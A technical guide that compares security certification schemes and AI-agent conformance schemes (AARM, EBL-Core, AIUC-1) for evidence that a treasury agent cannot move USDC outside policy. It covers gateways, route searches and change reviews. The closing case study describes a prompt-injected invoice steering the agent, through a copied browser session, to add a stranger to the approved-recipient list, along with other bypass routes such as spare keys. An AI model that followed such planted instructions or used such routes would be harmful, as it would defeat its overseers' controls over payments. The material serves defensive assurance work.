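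NIST, the US standards institute, publicly lists each "validated" module with a certificate that names the versions tested. "Compliant" has no such backing and usually means that the vendor believes the product meets the standard, or that the product contains a validated module somewhere.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, so data encrypted with it counts as "unprotected plaintext". This rule for federal agencies doesn't imply that unvalidated cryptography is weak, since a well-written library encrypts just as well before validation as after. But the rule settles who has to provide the evidence, and it removes any incentive to keep a product untested.

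The treasury company can apply the same default to agents by not counting a control toward the claim until someone has tested it. The company already treats an untested route to the money as open. Under the NIST rule, a vendor's assurance that its filter "follows best practice" would not count either.

People can also misread a valid certificate as covering what lies outside the module boundary. Suppose the company keeps the gateway's payment key in validated hardware. It then has good evidence that an intruder can't copy the key. But the hardware will sign a fraudulent transfer if the gateway's software requests it, because the decision to pay is made outside the module. A vendor that advertised the entire gateway as "FIPS validated" would wrongly imply that the certificate covers payment approval as well as key secrecy.

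### Separation that someone has to test

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that handle card data must meet, applies to a running environment. Its scope includes the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and anything else that could affect that data's security. If a business has one undivided network, all of it is in scope. Businesses therefore have a strong financial reason to divide the network (segmentation) and leave as much as possible out of the assessment.

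Under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, a system is out of scope only if it couldn't affect the security of card data even if an attacker controlled it. Version 4.0.1 requires a penetration test that covers every segmentation control in use and confirms that the controls work. The tester may be an employee, but not one who is responsible for those controls.

"The agent is isolated" is a claim about segmentation, and it should be tested as strictly as the card industry's rule requires. If the treasury company wants to leave the agent's server out of its review, it needs more than a network diagram. A tester should take control of that server, with whatever files and credentials it holds, and try to make a transfer. The rule would have required a similar test of the false statements about internet access in the AI laboratories' evaluations.

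### Integrity levels belong to a function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range for the probability of a dangerous failure. The range applies to the average probability that a function fails when needed if the function rarely has to act, and to the failure rate per hour if it acts often or continuously.

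| Level | Failure on demand, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level belongs to a safety function, such as "close the inlet valve when the pressure in the tank gets too high", and not to a product. Suppose the function needs a sensor with a failure probability of 0.004, a controller with 0.0005 and a valve with 0.008. If any of the three fails, the function fails, so for small, independent probabilities the total is approximately their sum:

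0.004 + 0.0005 + 0.008 = 0.0125

This is in the range for SIL 1, even though the sensor and the valve are each in the range for SIL 2 and the controller is in the range for SIL 3. A catalogue might truthfully describe the controller as suitable for SIL 3, but buying it doesn't give the plant a SIL 3 function.

How often engineers test the equipment also affects the result. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, the probability that it has failed by time t after a test is roughly λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. A valve with 0.016 hidden faults a year therefore has an average failure probability of 0.008 with yearly tests and 0.002 with tests every three months. The more frequent tests reduce the total for the function to 0.0065, which is in the range for SIL 2, with no new equipment. The standard also has requirements for the system's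 design and development process, so a low enough failure probability isn't sufficient to claim SIL 2.

A certified gateway, like the controller, is only one part of the chain that protects transfers out of treasury-01. A certificate should therefore include the words "for this action class", and the company should assess the whole chain.

However, the company shouldn't use the probabilities, because they describe random hardware failures, whereas an attacker can choose the worst moment. Even for ordinary software errors, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods for each level rather than requiring a calculated failure rate.

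### A date, a period and the parts left out

Auditors use a general standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance work on matters other than past financial statements. It requires suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before an auditor accepts an engagement, and Zhao and colleagues adapted these conditions for agents. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Neutrality would rule out a criterion such as "every transfer complied with whatever policy the gateway had loaded", because an employee who loosened the policy would loosen the test as well.

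In a SOC 2 report, an accountant judges a service company's controls against published criteria for security and related subjects. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A vendor that says it "has SOC 2" could mean either. For the treasury, a review of the gateway's settings on 1 November resembles a Type 1 report, but the claim covers the whole month, so it needs evidence like that in a Type 2 report.

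Even a Type 2 report gives weaker assurance than the treasury claim requires. Auditors commonly test a sample of cases. If an auditor picks 25 approvals at random and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of missing approvals could still be about 11 per cent, by the formula used for the software tests. An auditor can also report a few exceptions and still conclude that the controls gave reasonable assurance, but a single improper transfer would make the treasury claim false. The company doesn't have to rely on a sample, because it already matches every transfer with a permit.

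Under the "carve-out" method, a report names the service that a subcontractor provides and the controls that the vendor expects there, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the audit covers them too. Suppose the gateway's vendor runs it on another company's cloud servers and carves that company out. The auditor would then not test who at the cloud company can copy the gateway or its stored data. The treasury company should ask for the cloud company's own report and check that it covers November and the controls in question. If there isn't one, the claim should list the cloud company's conduct as an assumption.

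### An assurance case for the treasury

Certificates, tests, audit reports and logs each support a different part of a claim, and somebody has to show that together they support all of it. An assurance case is a structured argument that does this. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the international standard for its structure, calls for a top-level claim, an argument that connects it to narrower claims, evidence for those claims, and explicit assumptions. Practitioners also record "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine the case if true. A defeater may contradict a claim, discredit its evidence, or show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence.

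For the treasury, the top-level claim is that no USDC can leave treasury-01 in November unless the transfer satisfies policy version 3. The argument is that the payment service moves money only for a caller with a valid credential, only the gateway has one, the gateway permits only transfers that satisfy the policy, and nobody has tampered with the approved list it uses.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
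|---|---|---|
| The payment service moves money only on a valid credential | The service's contract and its auditor's report | The service can take back a deposit that it credited by mistake, without anyone's credential |
| Only the gateway had a working credential all month | The service's history of keys, sessions and allowances, and the company's own search | The history leaves out logins through the service's mobile app |
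| The gateway permits only transfers that satisfy the policy | Test results for release 4.2, and a proof of the daily limit | The company installed release 4.3 on 14 November |
| The approved list had only entries that two people had signed for and not since removed | The signed history of the list | Someone restored an old backup, which brought back a removed recipient |

The doubt about deposits is the most instructive because it involves no attacker and no faulty control. If the service reversed its own mistaken deposit, USDC would leave the account without a permit, making the claim false as written. The company can fix this in October by excluding such reversals, up to the amount of the mistaken deposit. This exclusion is acceptable because it takes one effect out of the claim without exempting any route by which USDC could leave the account.

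The company needs facts to answer the other doubts, so it has to ask the payment service about the app, rerun the tests on the new release and compare the live list with its signed history. Until it does, the claim stays undecided. An author can make a weak case look strong by recording only doubts that are easy to answer, so the assessor should add other doubts.

### What a later change does

All these schemes have to deal with systems that change after the assessment, and with attackers who improve even when the system doesn't.

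| Scheme | If the system changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The developer analyses the impact. The certification body then extends the certificate to the new version or requires a re-evaluation. | The sponsor can ask for a re-assessment against new attacks |
| FIPS 140-3 | The certificate covers only the listed versions, so the vendor submits the new one | The validation leaves the active list, normally after five years |
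| PCI DSS | The business retests segmentation after any change to it, and confirms the scope after a significant change | It repeats both at least once a year, or every six months for service providers |
| IEC 61508 | Engineers analyse the impact and return to the affected stage of development | Engineers repeat the periodic tests on which the failure probability depends |
| SOC 2 | The report describes significant changes within its period | No audit evidence covers the days after the period until the next report |
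| Assurance case | The author revises the claims and evidence that the change affects | The author adds new doubts as people discover them |

The Common Criteria treat product changes and newly discovered attacks as separate reasons a certificate can go out of date. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules from the committee that maintains the standard, allows a developer to extend a certificate after a minor change. But this "maintenance" covers only whether the change weakened the evidence, and gives no assurance about attacks discovered since the original certificate. For that, evaluators have to repeat the vulnerability analysis, even if the code hasn't changed. The treasury company needs both kinds of check, because a new prompt injection technique can appear in a month when the gateway stays on release 4.2.

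It can be hard to tell whether a change is minor. atsec's *A multi level model for Common Criteria certificate maintenance* describes the extremes as easy to classify and the cases in between as very difficult. Small changes also add up. IPA, which runs the Japanese scheme, tells developers who have used maintenance several times to check the total change since the original certificate, not just the change since the last version. Otherwise, ten small updates to a gateway's rules could each pass as minor while together replacing most of what the evaluators examined.

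Strict rules about versions can discourage repairs. In July 2003 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows 2000 that the Blaster worm exploited a few weeks later. The evaluated configuration didn't include that patch, so a customer could either run the certified version or close the hole. Cisco describes the same choice for cryptographic modules, between an unvalidated version with fixes and a validated one with known vulnerabilities. The treasury company should install an urgent fix and treat the claim as undecided until it has rerun the tests, because losing a month's verdict does less harm than leaving a known hole open.

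A certificate without an effective expiry date has the opposite problem. According to *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, an entry in the sec-certs certificate database, the Windows certificate was valid until September 2012. Microsoft had stopped issuing regular security updates for Windows 2000 in July 2010.

### Where the comparison fails

To certify the treasury agent itself, evaluators would need a description of its security functions and of every interface through which someone could affect them. The gateway's transfer interface has a few fields, and fixed rules determine the answer for each combination of values. The agent's main interface accepts any text, and its answer may depend on the wording of an invoice it read an hour ago. If the agent has a shell, it can also write programs that didn't exist during the evaluation. The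 evaluators could test a thousand invoices and still learn little about how the agent would handle one written to get past it.

Impact analysis would also fail. After an ordinary software update, an engineer can often show that the code for one function is unchanged. But a new version of a language model may change its response to any input, so the engineer can't say which old results still hold.

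The vendor could avoid these problems by leaving the model outside the boundary. The model would then be part of the surroundings, so the vendor could state as an assumption that the model follows its instructions, and nobody would test it. The claim would have the same weakness as the Windows certificate, which assumed cooperative users.

The treasury claim also leaves the model outside the evaluated system, but treats it as a possible attacker. Evaluators can therefore check the gateway against definite rules about amounts, recipients, totals and grants without understanding why the agent proposed a transfer. If the company changes models, it has to search for routes again because the new model may come with new tools or credentials, but it doesn't have to evaluate the gateway's rules again.

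This approach works less well when the rule requires judgement. A gateway can compare a recipient with a list, but it can't decide by a fixed rule whether an email reveals confidential information. If a second model makes that decision, the enforcement point also has open-ended behaviour. A company could then seek certification for a narrower rule, such as "emails go only to addresses at listed companies", and report the second model's error rates separately.

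PCI DSS and SOC 2 are closer to a deployment claim than a product certificate is, because they cover running organisations. But their yearly assessments suit a firewall better than an agent that can acquire a new credential in an afternoon, so the treasury company has to monitor the credentials throughout the month.

### The paperwork objection

Shapiro also complained that the Windows certificate rewarded documentation. He compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers, and wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. The incentives also favor an undemanding evaluation, because the developer pays the laboratory, as NIAP's report explains, and can choose requirements that are easy to meet. Buyers then compare products by the level, a single number, without reading what it refers to.

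The complaint about code is overstated. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) quotes the official method, under which EAL4 evaluators examine part of the code, run independent tests and look for vulnerabilities themselves. The assurance requirements that sec-certs extracted for the Windows evaluation include code examination. NIAP reports that the evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and added tests where they found gaps.

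But Jarvis's quotation also shows that the search for vulnerabilities only had to establish that the product could resist attackers with low attack potential. Shapiro (2002) wrote in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, part of a mailing-list discussion a few days after the certificate, that systems at this level were routinely hacked, whatever businesses thought of them. More thorough paperwork would not have prevented those attacks.

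The better defence of the documents is that Shapiro based his criticism on them. The warning about hostile attackers is on the ninth page of a public profile. If Microsoft had only announced that independent experts had found Windows secure, critics would have had nothing specific to dispute. Jarvis and Shapiro agree that the level means little to a buyer who hasn't checked the requirements behind it. That supports publishing the scope and assumptions in the same sentence as the claim, where a buyer can't miss them, but it doesn't justify spending millions of dollars on the rest.

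The treasury company can decide which documents are worth writing by asking what discovery would prove each one wrong. A credential inventory is worth writing because a tester could disprove it by finding one unlisted key. A manual stating that employees take payment security seriously fails this test because no theft would prove it wrong.

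## Choose a conformance scheme for agents and keep the claim current

Several schemes let a vendor claim conformance for software that runs or controls AI agents. The treasury company may come across four of them when it chooses a gateway: AARM, EBL-Core, a draft method for checking agents' records, and a commercial certificate called AIUC-1. For each one, it needs to know what the claim covers, who checks it, whether anyone has to look for a bypass, and how long the result lasts.

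### AARM

AARM's *Conformance Requirements* list six mandatory and three recommended requirements. A system that meets the six mandatory ones can claim Core conformance, and one that meets all nine can claim Extended conformance.

| Requirement | Level | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Interception | Core | Intercept every action an agent starts before it runs, with no bypass |
| R2 Context | Core | Keep track of the agent's intent, earlier actions and the conversation |
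| R3 Policy evaluation | Core | Compare each action with the policy and with the agent's stated intent |
| R4 Decisions | Core | Be able to allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or demand further authorisation |
| R5 Receipts | Core | Produce a tamper-evident record of every action it evaluates |
| R6 Identity | Core | Bind each record cryptographically to an agent's identity |
| R7 Drift | Extended | Measure how far actions stray from the original request |
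| R8 Export | Extended | Send records to monitoring tools in a standard format |
| R9 Least privilege | Extended | Limit the agent's credentials and tools when it acts |

R1 forbids any bypass, but only for actions that an agent starts, so it doesn't cover the nightly fee job or an employee's transfer on the payment service's website. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author co-leads AARM, lists four checks under R1. Denied actions must not run, denied or deferred actions must have no effect on the target, the system must have no mode that skips the policy, and it must record the reason for each refusal. A gateway could pass all four checks even if the month-end script's key were still on the agent's server, because the script never sends the gateway a request to deny.

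Removing credentials closed more of the treasury's routes than any other change, but R9 is only a recommendation. A Core product can therefore leave an agent with far more access than it needs.

According to Resilient Cyber, AARM measures drift by converting the user's request and the agent's action into numerical representations of their meaning and comparing them. This could catch an agent asked to summarise revenue that starts sending financial records to an outside address. It is less promising for payments. If the user asks the agent to pay the hosting bill and it pays a forged hosting invoice, the request and the action are about the same subject and only the recipient is wrong.

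If the gateway uses a "modify" decision to reduce a transfer from 12,000 USDC to 10,000 to fit the limit, the approvers signed for a different transfer. EBL-Core would require a new decision and a new grant, so a company that combines the two schemes should treat a modified action as a new request.

To claim conformance, a vendor completes AARM's testing protocol, compiles evidence for each requirement and discusses the system with the working group. It must also run the system in production with real agents, then submit the evidence and wait up to 14 days for a conformance report. AARM's published steps do not name the body that writes the report, set an expiry date or require anyone to repeat the vendor's tests. Errico intended the requirements to let people evaluate vendors' claims objectively, which will be difficult if the reviewer has only the vendor's evidence.

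AARM's site presents it as a specification of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security standards. The CSA press release *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) partly confirms this, reporting that Vanta, a member company, contributed AARM to CSA's AI foundation and that Errico still leads the work as chair of its working group. The release does not mention CSA testing or certifying products.

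Vendors already use the scheme in marketing. Airia (2026) announced that AARM conformance certifies that its gateway "intercepts every agent-initiated action before execution". The gateway can do this in a customer's deployment only if every action reaches it. A buyer should ask for the conformance report and ask which release it covers and what the reviewer tested.

### EBL-Core

Of the four schemes, EBL-Core comes closest to supporting a claim about one action class. Wu and colleagues have published tests only for financial transfers, so a vendor that has passed them has no EBL-Core evidence about emails. Other kinds of action need their own profile, a version of the rules for that kind. A profile for disclosing data, for example, would bind an approval to the exact fields, recipient, channel and purpose.

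Anyone can run the published tests. Wu and colleagues also say a fuller set should include cases such as an operational policy that would permit something the root policy forbids, or evidence that expires between the decision and the use of the grant. Two conforming programs should reach the same decision for the same reason and reject the same malformed requests, but they may record their reasoning differently. Wu and colleagues leave comparisons between independently developed implementations to future work.

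Even full conformance can't rule out a bypass, because a spare key on the agent's server is outside the gateway and wouldn't change any of the gateway's test results.

### A draft method for checking records

Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, proposes a way to test software that checks agents' records rather than software that controls their actions. It has three tiers:

- *Binding*: the software puts each record into a standard form, computes its fingerprint and follows references to other records correctly.
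- *Single records*: it correctly checks one record of a given type, such as a permission or an account of what an agent did.
- *Compositions*: it correctly decides whether several records concern the same action and together justify a conclusion.

For the treasury, a composition could be a permit from the gateway and the payment service's record of the transfer.

Each test is a fixed input with an expected result. A test suite must include good records that the software accepts and defective records on which it refuses to give any verdict. For each kind of defect, the suite must also remove the condition under test and confirm that the result changes. If the result stays the same, the test doesn't check that condition and fails conformance. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's method of weakening one rule at a time uses the same idea. A language model may suggest cases, but the expected results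 must come from the fixed rules.

Mih reports a trial that shows why such strictness is useful. Two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of tests, partly because of a precondition that neither side had stated. The treasury company should apply the same method to the program that matches its account statement with the gateway's log.

Like any check of records, the method can detect a transfer made without a permit only if its inputs include the payment service's record, and it can't detect an unused route.

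This is an individual submission on the IETF's site, dated 31 July 2026 and expiring on 1 February 2027. Mih, who works for Action State Group, has left the algorithm for generating composition tests, and the format of the rules those tests depend on, to a later revision. A vendor can use the test method now, but a claim of full conformance would mean little.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 works more like a conventional certificate. According to the *Response to Consultation* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess the controls of an identified agent system, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Two audit firms describe their parts in the same way. Sensiba writes the final audit report and sends it to AIUC, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI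 Certification* offers an audit of operational controls.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence includes the settings that restrict its tools, limits on transactions and records of tool calls; human approval is optional. A tester then tries unauthorised actions. Outside experts must run such tests at least every three months, according to the copy of the requirement in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*.

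Repeated attacks by outsiders provide valuable evidence, which many claims about agents lack. But a test of tool calls starts with the agent's tools, so testers might find the month-end script through the shell but would have no reason to find an allowance that belongs to a former contractor.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team helps applicants find and close gaps in a process that usually takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC then certifies the result. It also sells insurance for agents. This could make it more careful if it has to pay when agents it certified fail, but it still earns money from issuing certificates. The outside auditors reduce the conflict but don't remove it. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

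The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark on their entries in its public registry. CSA contributed to the standard, so the mark is not an independent endorsement. An entry may also name the whole company when the certificate covers only certain agents. The buyer should ask which agent, tools and model versions the auditors examined, and ask for the latest quarterly test. The buyer should also ask which version of the standard applied, since Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, describes AIUC-1 as updated every quarter.

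### Which scheme supports which part of the claim

| Scheme | What the claim covers | Who checks it | Search for a bypass | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | A control system, such as a gateway | The vendor tests it and submits evidence for a report | R1 forbids bypass, but its listed checks include no search for other routes | The published steps set no expiry date |
| EBL-Core | An implementation, for one kind of action | Anyone can run the published tests | No, the deployment has to establish this | It applies to the version tested |
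| Mih's draft | Software that checks records | Anyone can run tests written to the method | No | Until a relevant rule or format changes |
| AIUC-1 | Identified agent systems | Outside auditors and AIUC | Testers attempt unauthorised tool calls | Tests every three months and a yearly review of controls |

The treasury company could choose a gateway with EBL-Core's tests, use AARM as a list of questions for vendors, and treat AIUC-1 as evidence about an agent it buys. None of them replaces the search for routes to treasury-01. If the company can afford only one outside check, it should pay someone to attack its deployment.

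AIUC says a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled in the customer's environment. It recommends a separate assessment that names the system, its permitted limits, the evidence, the remaining risks and the person who decided to go ahead. That assessment is close to the treasury claim, but the treasury claim has a stricter standard than AIUC's, which is whether controls are suitable and effective.

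### What official guidance and EU law require

A vendor may also claim to follow official guidance. Zhao and colleagues reviewed several texts as they stood in September 2026 and found none that identifies the records needed to settle a particular claim about an agent.

Two of these texts are initial public drafts from NIST. AI 300-1 covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A model could therefore be fully documented even though nobody has recorded who can edit the approved list. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for what people want to know. For instance, a high score on simulated payments may not carry over to the company's own gateway.

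OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a list of ten main risks for AI agents. In one entry, ASI02, it asks operators to log the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. This is useful for the treasury because a log without recipients can't show whether it kept to its list of approved recipients. But the OWASP list doesn't include pass criteria, so a vendor that says it "covers the OWASP top ten" has said which problems it considered and still needs to show that its controls work.

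The EU AI Act's legal duties on event records and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

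An agent that pays a company's suppliers doesn't obviously fall into either group. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a claim about its actions. A system could keep the required logs and still leave a way to bypass its controls.

### Which changes reopen the evidence

Renewing a claim on fixed dates isn't enough for an agent whose tools and access change often. If relevant changes happen at random, on average once every ten days, the chance of going 30 days without one is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. With a test every three months, the latest result will usually describe an earlier version of the system.

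AIUC suggests reassessing a system after any change that could reasonably alter its risks, how well a control works or an earlier conclusion. The triggers it lists include changes to models, prompts, tools, credentials, approval thresholds and critical suppliers, as well as incidents and new threats. A company need not repeat every test if it can show that the change left the rest of the system unaffected. The table applies this guidance to the treasury.

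| Change | Evidence to reopen | Evidence that usually stands | Whom to tell beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of ordinary payments with the real agent, the error rates of any filter that uses the model, and the route search if the model comes with new tools | Refusal tests in which people wrote the requests | Security team and the agent's operators |
| Tool | Route search, tests of alternative paths, and the list of parties who can cause a transfer | Tests of the gateway's rules | Security team and assessor |
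| Credential | Evidence that only the gateway has a working one, including an attempt to use the old key | Tests of the gateway's rules | Security team and payment service |
| Policy | Tests of the changed rules, the wording of the claim, and unused grants | Route search, unless different people can now edit the policy | Approvers, assessor and anyone relying on the claim |
| Connector between the gateway and the payment service | Tests that the gateway recognises every kind of transfer and handles lost connections | History of the approved list | Security team and payment service |
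| Administrator | The list of parties who can cause a transfer, alone or together | Tests of the gateway's rules | Security team, IT and assessor |

The last row is easy to overlook because the software doesn't change. In the earlier analysis, security and IT could together install an altered gateway. If an engineer moves from security to IT and keeps their old access, they can install one alone.

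A policy change can affect the claim and the grants differently. If version 4 lowers the transfer limit from 10,000 USDC to 8,000 and changes nothing else, every transfer it permits also satisfies version 3, so the claim can remain true. But Wu and colleagues' EBL-Core requires the exact policy version, even when the new policy is stricter, so a grant issued under version 3 stops working. If version 4 instead raises the limit to 12,000, a permitted transfer could contradict the claim. The company should then end the claim before the new policy takes effect and write another.

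Some changes happen without anyone in the company requesting them: a model provider may update a hosted model, or the payment service may add a new kind of transfer. Contracts should require notice of such changes. Every night, the company can also compare its tools, releases, policies, administrators and active keys with the recorded versions, and investigate any difference that has no change request.

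### When to suspend or withdraw the claim

If a change, such as an urgent security fix, makes some evidence out of date, the company should suspend the claim until it has repeated the relevant tests. For a planned change, it can avoid suspending the claim by testing the new component in a separate copy before adding it to the live system.

A suspension needs a deadline, such as five working days. Without one, the company could leave an inconvenient test undone for months while customers kept relying on the old statement. If the company misses the deadline, it should withdraw the claim for the period it can't support.

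The company must withdraw the claim at once if it finds an improper transfer or a usable route to one within the threat model. It must tell everyone it gave the claim to, including the auditor, and give the date the problem began. If someone created a second key on 3 November and the security team found it on 20 November, a notice that gave only the later date would leave out 17 days of exposure.

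### A new browser tool

On 12 November, the finance team asks to replace the treasury agent's browser with one that can log in to suppliers' websites and download invoices. To save time, one of the two finance employees who sign changes to the approved list has set up the new browser with a copy of her own browser profile, which contains her supplier logins. The person responsible for the claim keeps the new browser switched off while the security team reviews it.

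The gateway's release, policy and credential have not changed, so the tests of its limits and grants are still valid. The team has to redo the route search, starting from the payment service. It finds that the copied profile has no login there, so the browser can't make a transfer, create a key or grant an allowance.

The search also covers the gateway's inputs, where the team finds a problem. The profile contains the employee's open session on the system where she signs changes to the approved list. After she uses her signing key in the morning, that system accepts further signatures from the same session for eight hours.

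An invoice with planted instructions could therefore lead the agent to add a stranger to the list in her name. If the second finance employee misused his access to provide the other signature, the gateway would permit a transfer to the stranger. This creates a new minimal coalition, {agent's server, finance employee 2}. The claim's threat model includes an attacker with exactly that access, so switching on the browser would make the claim false, even though the gateway would work as designed and nobody would have copied a payment key.

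The gateway's conformance results would not change either. AIUC lists new tools and identities as material changes, but if the company waited for the next scheduled test, the route could stay open for almost three months.

The company makes three changes. It gives the browser a new profile with only supplier logins, blocks its access to the payment service and the approved-list system, and requires the signing key for every change to the list. The last change matters most because it also protects against a session copied to some other machine. The team then runs these tests:

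| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Download an invoice from a supplier's website | The download works |
| Have an employee sign a harmless change to the list from her own computer | The system accepts her signature |
| Try to sign the same kind of change from the agent's browser with a copy of her session | The list's history shows no new signature |
| Repeat that attempt with the address block switched off | Still no new signature |
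| Open a reset link for treasury-01 in the agent's browser | The payment service lists no new key |

The employee's successful signature shows that the system was working when it refused the agent. Switching off the address block tests the signing rule separately, because the block could otherwise hide a fault in the rule.

All the tests pass on 14 November, and the company switches on the browser. It records a new version of the route inventory from that date and gives the assessor both versions with the test results. It also tells the finance employees that they will need their signing keys for each change.

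If the finance team had switched on the browser on 12 November without asking, and the security team had found the open session on the 15th, the November claim would be false even if the list's history showed no misuse. The company would have to withdraw the claim and give the auditor those dates. It could then make a new claim for 16 to 30 November if it had closed the route and repeated the tests by the end of the 15th.
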